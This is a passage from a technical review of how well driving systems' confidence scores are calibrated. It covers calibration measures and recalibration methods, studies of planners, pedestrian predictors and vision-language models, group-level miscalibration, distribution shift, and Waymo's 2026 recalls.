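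The last way to define a correct choice is by the best outcome in simulation. In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) simulated eight candidate trajectories at each decision. A trajectory scored 0 if it led to an at-fault collision or left the road, and otherwise scored according to its progress. One of their measures counts a choice as correct if its score equals the highest of the eight. A safe trajectory that is slightly slower than the best therefore counts as wrong, just as a crash does, and adding a ninth, better candidate can turn a correct choice into a wrong one. For this reason, they also report how far each choice fell short of the best score.

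A collision-based definition fits the cost formula best for a threshold on "proceed", provided it states a time limit and also counts near misses and forced braking. Whichever definition the engineers choose, they have to use the same one to fit and test the scores and to set the threshold.

### The outcome of the action not taken

Road records contain only the outcome of the action that the car took. If the controller proposed "go" and the car waited, nobody knows whether going would have been safe. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe the same problem in child welfare, where an investigation can prevent the harm that a model predicted and so make a good prediction look wrong. In their notation, adapted to the car,

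$$Y=T\,Y^{1}+(1-T)\,Y^{0},$$

where $T$ is 1 if the car goes and 0 if it waits, $Y^1$ is the outcome of going and $Y^0$ the outcome of waiting. The records hold $Y$, but calibrating a score for "go" requires $Y^1$ for every proposal, including those the car rejected.

Suppose a controller proposes "go" 100 times with a calibrated score of 0.80, so 80 of the crossings would go well and 20 wouldn't. A test driver stops 15 of the bad ones and, out of caution, 10 of the good ones. The car completes the other 75 crossings, and 70 of them (93%) go well. An engineer who looked only at completed crossings would conclude that 0.80 was far too low. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports the same effect in simulations, where a perfectly calibrated model looked miscalibrated when outcomes were not missing at random.

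Statisticians correct for this by weighting each observed case by one divided by its chance of being in the data. In the example, good crossings went ahead seven times in eight and bad ones one time in four. The 70 good crossings therefore count as 80, the 5 bad ones count as 20, and the success rate returns to 80%.

The weights are hard to find. The one-in-four figure depends on how the stopped crossings would have ended, which is unknown. Engineers would have to estimate each crossing's chance of going ahead from the recorded circumstances, and that works only if the records include everything that influenced both the driver's decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues note that nobody can test this assumption from the data. If the test driver stopped the car after noticing that a cyclist was looking at a phone, and the software recorded only the cyclist's position, the weights will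 be wrong.

The method also works only if every action has some chance of being taken. A car with a threshold of 0.95 never goes when "go" scores 0.6, so its records contain no outcomes to weight for that score.

Simulation can fill the gap if the simulated road users behave realistically. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. An engineer could try to find out what the software would have done by letting the simulated car keep slowing while replaying everyone else's recorded movements. The vehicle behind would then run into the car, because it had no reason to brake in the recording. In such cases Waymo replaces the recorded movements with a model of human reactions, and the team calls the results "informative, but not definitive".

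Simulating every rejected action also takes a lot of computing. The AlpaSafe study needed 12,600 runs to cover eight candidates at each of 1,575 decisions. At about 111 seconds each, the runs would take about 16 days if done one after another.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, engineers usually start by drawing a reliability diagram. They sort the proposals into bins by score, then plot the fraction correct in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

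The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For $n$ proposals in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the fraction correct in a bin and conf is the bin's average score. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest of these gaps.

The table shows an illustration with 1,000 invented proposals.

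| Score | Proposals | Average score | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 250 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 400 | 0.70 | 284 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 300 | 0.90 | 267 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Above 0.95 | 50 | 0.98 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.012, so the scores are off by about one percentage point on average. But the top bin has six mistakes in 50, while its average score implies one. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because if the true success rate were 0.98, six or more mistakes in 50 would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

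The top bin has little effect on the ECE because it contains only 5% of the proposals, but it has a large effect on safety if the car acts only on scores above 0.95. That threshold is the break-even point when a failure loses 19 times as much as a success gains. If a success gains 1 unit, each accepted proposal would gain 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.60 units on average at a success rate of 0.98. At the actual rate of 0.88, it loses 1.40 units on average.

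The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 proposals go into one bin, the ECE falls to 0.004, because scores that are too low cancel out some of those that are too high. Van Calster and colleagues recommend looking at the plot, with confidence intervals, instead of relying on a summary number.

Checking very high scores takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that proposals scored 0.9999 are right at least 99.99% of the time, an engineer would need about 30,000 such proposals with no mistakes.

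Two other measures need no bins. With $s_i$ for the score of proposal $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it was correct and 0 if not,

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_{i}(s_i-y_i)^2,$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\big[y_i\ln s_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss, and on average no set of scores can beat the true probabilities. The log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong proposal scored 0.98 adds 0.96 to the Brier sum and 3.9 to the log-loss sum. At 0.9999, it adds almost exactly 1 to the Brier sum and 9.2 to the log-loss sum. A wrong proposal scored exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite, which could easily happen with a score based on 64 simulated futures. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, prefer the Brier score for this reason.

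### Calibrated scores that can't separate safe from dangerous

A controller can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing when to go. In the table, 695 of the 1,000 proposals are correct. If the controller had given every proposal a score of 0.695, its ECE would be zero, lower than the original scores' 0.012. But a wide gap and a dangerous one would get the same score, and any threshold would accept all the proposals or none.

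The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank safe proposals above unsafe ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct proposal has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1. If every proposal in the table has its bin's average score, the AUROC is 0.73.

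The Brier score measures both properties. On the same assumption, it is 0.178 for the table and 0.212 for the constant, so the slightly miscalibrated scores correctly rank as better. Only 0.0006 of the 0.178 comes from miscalibration. The rest arises because each bin contains both right and wrong proposals.

Good discrimination doesn't ensure calibration either. Van Calster and colleagues examined a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a patient at extremely high risk would then appear not to need advanced surgery.

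### Repairing the scores

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the controller by fitting a function that converts its raw scores into better calibrated ones. The three standard methods differ in how flexible this function is, but all of them need proposed actions that were not used in training, that have scores and known outcomes, and that come from the conditions in which the car will drive.

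*Temperature scaling* fits one number, $T$:

$$q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from it. For a choice between two actions, this is the same temperature as in the softmax of action values, but it is now fitted to recorded outcomes. Because the method fits only one number, a small data set is enough, but it can't correct a fault that affects only some scores. In the table, a $T$ of about 1.95 would lower the top bin from 0.98 to the correct 0.88, but it would also lower the third bin from 0.90 to 0.75, although 0.89 of that bin's proposals are correct.

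*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in $q=\sigma(az+b)$, where $z$ is the controller's raw output. That output doesn't have to be a probability, so an engineer could use the gap in action value. The shift $b$ can correct scores that are all too high or all too low, which temperature scaling can't do because it always leaves 0.5 unchanged.

A shift would help the AlpaSafe selector. Only 289 of the 12,600 simulated runs ended in an at-fault collision, so Wang and colleagues gave each collision about 43 times the weight of a run without one during training. This teaches the network to spot collisions, but also inflates its estimates of their probability. In theory, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of about 1 in 44, and a shift of $-\ln 43$ would correct this. The team uses the outputs only to compare candidates, not as calibrated probabilities.

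*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, but it needs more data and can fit noise in a small set. Applied to the four bins in the table, it would leave the first at 0.40 and change the second to 0.71. The success rate drops from 0.89 in the third bin to 0.88 in the fourth, so it would merge the two and give their 350 proposals a score of 0.889. No proposal would then pass a threshold of 0.95, which is correct because none of the four bins had a success rate that high.

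None of these methods can correct a bad ranking. Suppose a dangerous gap scores 0.8 and a safe one 0.6. A function that keeps the order of scores can bring the two closer together or make them equal, but it can't score the safe gap higher. Any threshold that accepts the safe gap will also accept the dangerous one. Berta and colleagues cite a general result that rescaling can't reduce the part of the Brier score that comes from giving right and wrong cases the same score. To reduce that part, the controller needs better information or a better model.

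However, rescaling can change the order of proposals from different controllers. If an engineer fits a separate function for each controller, an intersection controller's 0.96 may become 0.88 while a lane-change controller's 0.90 does not change. An executor that picks the highest score would then switch to the lane change.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) dates Platt scaling to 1999 and the use of isotonic regression for calibration to 2002. Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017, after finding that large image classifiers were much more confident than accurate. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its log loss by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling worked best on most of their data sets and became a common default.

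More recent comparisons don't support a single default method. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, quadratic scaling and beta calibration, which all fit smooth curves. Plain isotonic regression did worse than a version that replaces its steps with sloping lines. The benefit of correcting the scores also varied widely. On image tasks, the uncorrected scores beat fewer than a fifth of the competing methods, but on one large group of older models they did about as well as the average method.

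*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of telephone customers who cancel their contracts, found a different ranking. Isotonic regression was best for four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on models that gave extra weight to the rarer outcome in training. The paper attributes this failure to scores that cluster in two groups. Temperature scaling's inability to shift scores may also have contributed.

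The choice of measure affects such rankings. Berta and colleagues found that methods based on bins did well on ECE but made the predictions worse by the Brier score, so they recommend judging a repair by how much it lowers the Brier score. Mao and colleagues instead compared seven repair methods for their camera-driven car and chose the one with the lowest ECE. The ECE is an average, so it can also fall while the largest gap in any bin grows. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling and isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.157 to 0.039 and 0.032 respectively, but the largest gap rose from 0.36 to 0.46 and 0.48. The largest gap often comes from a bin with few cases, so part of the rise may be noise.

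Another option is to train for calibration from the start. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, argue that correcting calibration after training uses up scarce data and doesn't improve the underlying prediction. Their pedestrian predictor outputs regions where a person is likely to be, and its training penalises regions that contain the person more or less often than their stated probability. This requires access to the network's training, whereas rescaling needs only the scores and outcomes.

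## How well calibrated are the scores of driving systems?

Nissan's patents include no tests of the confidence scores they describe, and neither do the calibration studies below. It is therefore unknown whether proposals scored above 0.95 in such a design would be right more than 95% of the time. The closest evidence comes from systems that score something else, such as the collision risk of a trajectory or the answer to a question about a traffic scene. Each study's results apply only to its own definition of "correct".

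### Collision risk in simulated towns

The planner by Li and colleagues comes closest to scoring an action such as "proceed", because it estimates the probability that the car can keep following a trajectory without hitting anyone. The team tested these estimates on 22 routes in two simulated towns excluded from the training data. At each of 5,962 moments, they projected 15 trajectories forward at constant speed and checked whether each touched another road user within four seconds.

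The table gives the results for a car that combines its own detections with those of a roadside sensor.

| Predicted risk | Observed frequency of contact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |

Predicted risks of 0.35 or more are higher than the observed risks. The planner rejects trajectories with a predicted risk above 0.3, which corresponds to an observed risk of about 0.2. When the predicted risk is zero, the observed risk is higher, by an amount that depends on how much the car can detect.

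| Evidence available to the car | Zero-risk trajectories that hit someone | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own detections | 7.1% | 0.074 |
| Adds a roadside sensor | 2.9% | 0.073 |
| Adds other vehicles' detections and plans | 2.4% | 0.079 |

The error at a predicted risk of zero matters more because it can reverse a decision. With the rewards from the yielding-car example, going is worth about −340 at a risk of 0.35 and about −230 at a risk of 0.24. Waiting is worth −1, so the controller waits either way. At a predicted risk of zero, going is worth +10, so the controller goes. If the true risk is 7.1%, going is worth about −62, and at 2.4% it is worth about −14, so waiting would be better in both cases.

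These values overstate the harm because the projected cars never brake and other road users don't react to them, so some of the contacts would never happen in traffic. But the asymmetry remains, and a stricter limit can't remove it, because a predicted risk of zero passes any limit.

Li and colleagues also replayed 53 simulated scenarios with different limits. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the share of decisions that would have led to a contact only slightly, from 7.8% to 7.3%. In scenarios without conflict, it raised the share of decisions that triggered an alarm from 5.4% to 11.4%.

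The risk can be exactly zero because the predictor gives each road user only six possible paths. If none of the six crosses the car's trajectory, that road user adds no risk. A road user that no sensor detects also adds no risk.

Detection errors seem to matter more than prediction errors. With all the detections, 2.8% of the trajectories scored as zero-risk hit someone. When the team replaced the predicted paths with the paths that the detected road users really took, the figure fell only to 1.8%, so most of the remaining collisions probably involved road users whom the sensors missed or misplaced. Prediction still matters, since assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction raised the figure to 8.9%.

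The ECE hides all this. It is highest with the fullest evidence, although that setting has the fewest missed collisions.

On the 85 routes of the main driving test, the planner's preferred trajectory had a predicted risk of exactly zero at 63% of decisions. The predicted risk was above zero at some point in the three seconds before each of the 31 collisions on those routes, and above 0.3 before 27 of them. In a harder set of 72 scenarios, the team removed all pedestrians from the car's own sensor data. The car collided in 19 of these, and the predicted risk had stayed at zero before five of the collisions.

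### Predictions about pedestrians and drivers

Calibration is only worth improving if it leads to better decisions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested whether it does for a small simulated robot moving among pedestrians, so their results don't carry over directly to a car in traffic. They took four existing networks that predict where each person will be and trained each network twice, once in the usual way and once with their added penalty for miscalibration.

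A predicted region is correct if the person's actual position falls inside it. The table shows how often this happened for one network, averaged over four sets of recordings of real crowds.

| Stated probability | Usual training | Training for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 54% | 48% |
| 86% | 78% | 83% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% |

After the usual training, the regions predicted to contain a person were too large at low probabilities and too small at high ones. A person should have been outside the 99% region one time in 100, but this happened about one time in nine, which would put people at risk if a planner avoided only that region. Training for calibration roughly halved that error.

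The team then placed the robot in 268 scenarios taken from the recordings and gave the predictions to a planner that limits the probability of a collision. The robot succeeded if it reached its goal without hitting anyone or freezing. Four networks and four sets of recordings gave 16 comparisons between the two kinds of training. The success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On average it rose from 83% to 86%, but the robot took about 11% longer and travelled about 4% further.

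The size of the improvement in calibration seems to matter. In the ten comparisons where the average gap between stated and actual frequencies shrank by at least 0.038, the success rate rose in nine and stayed the same in one. In the other six, where the gap shrank by 0.034 or less, or grew, the success rate fell in five. This pattern fits the team's conclusion that small gains in calibration don't help the planner. The evidence is weak, though, because one set of recordings supplied only 44 scenarios, so a single failure there changes the success rate by more than two percentage points.

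Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. In one comparison, the network's average position error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but the robot's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. The robot also took twice as long to reach its goal, so it may have succeeded more often mainly because it was more cautious. The planning tests didn't include a network whose regions were simply enlarged, so they don't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of caution.

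Predictions of what other drivers will do can be fairly well calibrated. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) estimates the probability that a vehicle will change lane and updates it with each observation, much as a POMDP controller updates its belief. Before recalibration, the calibration error was below 10% for every model and below 6% for the best one. Isotonic regression and two other recalibration methods reduced it further. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the other driver does, so a well-calibrated 0.9 for "will change lane" does not determine how the car should respond.

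### The chance of staying on the track

Mao and colleagues predicted safety from camera images without first detecting objects. They tested eight networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car. The racing car counted as safe if it was on the track a given number of frames later, and the physical car counted as safe if it was in the right-hand lane. The table gives the ECE for the two cars, averaged over the eight networks.

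| Car | Frames ahead | ECE before repair | ECE after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| | 120 | 0.139 | 0.008 |
| | 180 | 0.196 | 0.015 |
| Small physical car | 30 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| | 60 | 0.172 | 0.091 |
| | 90 | 0.254 | 0.121 |

The scores become less well calibrated as the networks predict further ahead. Before repair, they also tended to be too extreme, with scores above 0.5 too high and scores below 0.5 too low. Repair removed more than 90% of the average error for the simulated car but only about half for the physical one. This may be partly because the team had less data for the physical car. They labelled only a little over 10,000 images for it in total, compared with 60,000 samples just for fitting the repairs on the simulated car.

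The networks' repaired ECE also varied widely, from 0.03 to 0.24 on the physical car at 90 frames, so the average is a poor estimate of any one network's ECE.

For one repaired network on the physical car, the study reports an ECE of 0.129 and a Brier score of 0.004. These can't both be right if they describe the same predictions, because the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.017. The broad pattern is probably sound, since it appears across many networks, but the individual figures deserve some caution.

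The racing car and the physical car drove alone, so these tests did not measure how well a system predicts what other people will do. "Safe" also refers only to a single later frame, so a car that leaves the lane and returns before that frame counts as safe.

### Scores from end-to-end planners

Calibration measurements are much harder to find for the scores that end-to-end planners give their own trajectories. One difficulty is that such a score often rates a trajectory's overall quality rather than the probability of a particular outcome, so engineers have no observed frequency to compare it with.

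"Calibration" can also have another meaning in this work. *D-JEPA* (2026) uses what it calls calibration examples to decide how long to train and how much to correct a planner's scores. It trains the system to match a benchmark's quality scores and to rank the best candidates correctly. This can improve the choice of trajectory, but it doesn't make a score of 0.9 correspond to a 90% probability.

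Li and colleagues tested the risk estimates they added to their planner, not the scores the planner uses to rank trajectories. However, they report an earlier experiment with a network that scored a planner's candidate trajectories by the chance of a contact within two seconds. On recorded frames it had not seen, the network had an AUROC of 0.945, which means it ranked dangerous trajectories above safe ones very well.

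The network did much worse on 19 simulated collisions in which a pedestrian had stepped into the lane. Using only the detected objects, it flagged the planner's choice one to two seconds before impact in just one case. When it also had roadside detections and the pedestrians' speeds, it flagged the choice in nine. The planner had already failed in these cases, so they were harder than average. But they are also the cases for which a car needs a risk score, and the AUROC on ordinary frames did not reveal how poorly the network handled them.

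### Vision-language models that answer driving questions

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures for vision-language models in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested five models with up to about ten billion parameters, small enough to be candidates for use in a car. Two were built for driving, including Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. "Correct" means a right answer to a question, so these results don't measure whether an action was safe.

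The table gives the range across the five models on clear images.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| French driving theory tests | 46–56% | 0.14–0.24 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Objects in street scenes | 35–50% | 0.19–0.55 | 0.52–0.67 |
| Distances and directions | 9–18% | 0.31–0.62 | 0.34–0.54 |

The ECE uses the model's confidence in its answer, while the AUROC uses a separate uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. Most of the AUROC results are close to 0.5, the level of chance.

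Many of the models were badly overconfident. Google's Gemma 4 answered 38% of the questions about street scenes correctly with an ECE of 0.55, which implies an average confidence of about 0.93 if its scores were always too high. When the team added artificial glare to the images, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. Its ECE rose by slightly more than its accuracy fell, so its confidence can hardly have dropped.

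DriveFusionQA, a model trained specifically on driving questions, had the lowest ECE in the table, at 0.14. On average, its confidence was closer to its accuracy than that of the other models. But its AUROC on the same questions was 0.49, so its uncertainty score was no better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily improve its confidence scores. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that strengthens the parts of an image the model already attends to. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the driving theory questions by 7.4 percentage points, but both its calibration and its AUROC got worse.

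### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. The most detailed calibration study of such models covers robot manipulation rather than driving. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested four models on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials for each set of tasks.

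These models output each movement as a series of tokens. In two of them, each token or group of tokens controls one part of the movement, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper. The confidence score is the average probability of the chosen tokens, usually measured before the robot starts to move. The study compares this score with the share of trials that succeed.

Training does not ensure that a model's confidence matches its success rate, because the token probabilities describe the next movement and not the outcome of the task. The two are still related, since a robot in a familiar situation tends to have both high confidence in its next movement and a high chance of success. For two of the models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was generally lower on the tasks at which they succeeded more often. This relationship was weaker for the other two, whose tokens don't correspond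 to separate parts of the movement.

The difference between confidence in the next movement and the chance of success becomes obvious late in a task. Calibration improved until about halfway through the task, as the robot gathered more information, then levelled off or got worse. If the robot has already knocked over a bottle, the chance of success may be zero, but the model can still assign a high probability to its next movement. Similarly, "brake" could get a very high score in a car that is about to crash because it is clearly the right action, even though it is too late to avoid the collision.

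Zollo and Zemel found two simple ways to improve the scores. The first was to reword the instruction 20 times and average the confidence across the versions, while the robot still followed the original instruction. This lowered the ECE in five of six settings, by up to about 40%. The second was to apply Platt scaling separately to each part of the movement, because some parts had up to twice the ECE of others. In some cases, this lowered the ECE by almost 20% compared with a single correction for the whole movement.

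The second result may be relevant to cars, which also combine different kinds of movement. A network could be well calibrated for braking and badly calibrated for steering, and one correction for both would leave errors in each. But the robot tests were all in simulation, mostly on tasks like those in the training data.

### Stated confidence compared with computed scores

None of these studies compares a stated confidence with a computed score on the same driving decisions, so the table compares different systems doing different tasks. It is mainly useful for seeing which scores someone has checked against outcomes.

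| Score | Checked against | ECE before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk from predicted paths (Li and colleagues) | Contacts in simulation | 0.07–0.08 |
| Belief about a lane change (*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*) | What the driver did | Below 0.10 |
| Network's probability of staying safe, average for two cars (Mao and colleagues) | Position on the track or in the lane | 0.11–0.25 |
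| Vision-language model's confidence in an answer (Mammen and colleagues) | Correct answers | 0.14–0.62 |
| Stated confidence in a driving action (Yao and colleagues) | Another model's votes | Not measured |

The score in the last row is the closest to the one in Nissan's patent, since it rates discrete actions such as stopping or changing lane. Yao and colleagues argue that their training method preserves the calibration of the large model's votes. But if the large model rates its choices at 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, a perfect copy will be just as overconfident. The team's tests don't measure how often an action scored 0.9 was right.

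Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence also may not make it check its own work. In the tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues also changed the part of the output that describes the image. The stated confidence stayed almost the same in 64–73% of comparisons before calibration training and in 70–79% after it.

Computed scores have a practical advantage over stated ones, such as a stated confidence of 0.9, because they have components that an engineer can check. When a predicted risk of zero turns out to be wrong, the engineer can find out whether the sensors missed someone or the predictor chose the wrong path.

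The calibration of ensembles is harder to judge. Averaging a single model's scores over reworded instructions made the robot scores better calibrated. Hoel and colleagues instead used ensembles that measured disagreement between networks. An engineer would have to fit that disagreement to recorded outcomes before comparing it with a threshold such as 0.95.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

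Predictions with near-certain scores were often less reliable than the scores implied. Some trajectories with no predicted risk hit someone, people were outside the regions meant to contain them 99% of the time in about one case in nine, and Gemma's answers were wrong most of the time despite its high confidence. This is a problem for any rule that acts on very high scores. Across the studies, repairing the scores usually lowered the average error, although it worked much better on the simulated racing car than on the physical one.

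The results conflict on whether performance and calibration improve together. They did for two of the robot models, but Alpamayo became less well calibrated as it became more accurate. Several networks that predict pedestrians' movements became better calibrated while their position errors grew.

The effect of extra information is also mixed. Extra detections reduced missed collisions in the simulated towns but did not lower the ECE. The robots' scores improved for the first half of a task and then stopped improving, even though the cameras kept supplying new images.

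Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure calibration. Zollo and Zemel mostly sorted their scores into 12 bins with equal numbers of trials. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) calculates the ECE with 15 bins of equal width, and adds a second measure with equally filled bins so that a few very confident predictions can't dominate the result. Because the ECE depends on how the scores are binned, a difference of a few hundredths between two studies doesn't show which system is better calibrated.

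## Why can a calibrated score still mislead a safety decision?

Even after an engineer recalibrates a controller's scores and confirms on a large set of recorded cases that proposals scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, the car can still go when it should wait. Calibration describes an average over the test cases, so a calibrated score can still mislead a safety decision at one junction, perhaps in conditions that the test hardly included.

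### Groups inside the average

Take 1,000 invented proposals, all scored 0.95.

| Conditions | Proposals | Correct | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 873 | 0.97 |
| Night, no cyclist | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| Night, cyclist nearby | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |

Across all 1,000 proposals, the score of 0.95 matches the proportion that are correct. However, it is slightly too low for the daytime proposals, of which 97% are correct, and much too high for the 100 made at night, of which only 77 are correct. If a wrong action loses 19 times as much as a right one gains, acting on a proposal breaks even when it has a 95% chance of being correct. Taking the gain from a right action as one unit, acting on these proposals gains an average of 0.40 units each by day and loses 3.60 units each at night. A calibration test that pooled all 1,000 proposals would not show this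 difference.

Calibration by group requires the score to be right within each group $g$ as well as overall:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid S=s,\;G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g.$$

The simplest way to calibrate scores within groups is to fit a separate rescaling function for each group, so that 0.95 becomes 0.97 by day and 0.77 at night. But the night score of 0.77 is still far too high when a cyclist is nearby. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups, such as night, rain and cyclists. One way to achieve it is to find the group with the largest remaining error, correct the scores for that group, and repeat until no group has a large error.

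Both methods need a lot of data. Measuring a success rate near 0.95 to within two percentage points takes about 460 cases. If 1% of proposals involve cyclists at night, an engineer has to collect about 46,000 proposals at that score to get 460 that do. Two light conditions, three weather conditions, four types of road user and five types of junction make 120 combinations, and many of these will be rarer than cyclists at night.

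The car also has to identify which group of driving situations it is in. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the controller applies the correction for a road without cyclists, which raises the confidence score when it should be lowered.

### When conditions change

A score can become wrong even if the software performs as well as before in each group. Suppose the operator of the car in the table starts a late-evening service, and the share of night driving rises from 10% to 60%. If the mix of night traffic stays the same, proposals scored 0.95 are now right only 85% of the time. This is the mildest form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers tested a system and those in which it now operates. An engineer who knows the success rate in each group and each group's new share of driving can recalculate the scores without new tests.

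That calculation does not help with conditions missing from the data. A scenario-specific controller's score also depends on the assumption that its model includes the true state. Suppose an intersection controller's model includes traffic lights and other cars but no police officers. The light is green, the cross traffic has stopped, and an officer in the junction is holding up a hand. The controller may well propose "proceed" with a score of 0.99. That score could be accurate for junctions without officers, but it does not account for the officer here.

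On 19 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and the other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

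Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Each recall appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred the cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department cited one case in which three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another in which a car became involved with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A video of the second case shows the car trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

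The company had recalled 3,871 cars for a similar problem that summer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software failed to recognise construction zones and gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception addresses only the first cause. A planner can assign a well-calibrated 99% probability to a lane being closed and still wrongly choose that lane, if its penalty for entering a closed lane is too small compared with its penalty for the hazards in the open one.

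The summer remedy changed the cars' priorities, improved their recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, so the cars in the October and November incidents already had a fix for closed lanes. That fix evidently did not cover every way a lane can be closed.

Waymo's internal scores are not public, and the summer filing contains none, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars entered the closed lanes with a high score, a low score or no score. The recalls are evidence that the software handled certain situations badly, but not that its scores were miscalibrated.

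One remedy for unfamiliar situations is a detector that flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Mao and colleagues mention two common measures. One is the distance from the new image to representative training images. The other is the rebuilding error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than strange ones, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Disagreement within an ensemble, which Hoel and colleagues used at simulated junctions, can serve the same purpose.

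Such detectors work best when something unfamiliar changes the whole image, as snow does. An image of a closed freeway lane is almost entirely familiar, with ordinary asphalt, ordinary lane markings and a few cones, but the cones mean that the lane is unsafe to enter.

False alarms are another difficulty, because a car that stopped for every alarm would itself be a hazard. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. Out of a million scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

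A car can also detect a hazard and still respond inadequately. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that, on higher-speed roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Mao and colleagues' system fine-tunes its safety evaluator, the network that judges whether an image shows a safe state, during operation when it detects a shift in conditions. Because no one labels the new images, the system adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its outputs, which moves them away from 0.5. In the team's tests, the adapted evaluators kept their accuracy high under shift and gave substantially fewer false positives.

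Lowering the entropy of the evaluator's scores works if the evaluator already favours the correct answer. If it gives a dangerous scene a 0.6 chance of being safe, lowering the entropy will push that score towards 1. Checking which answer it favours requires labelled cases from the new conditions, and the method was meant to work without them.

### Too few failures to count

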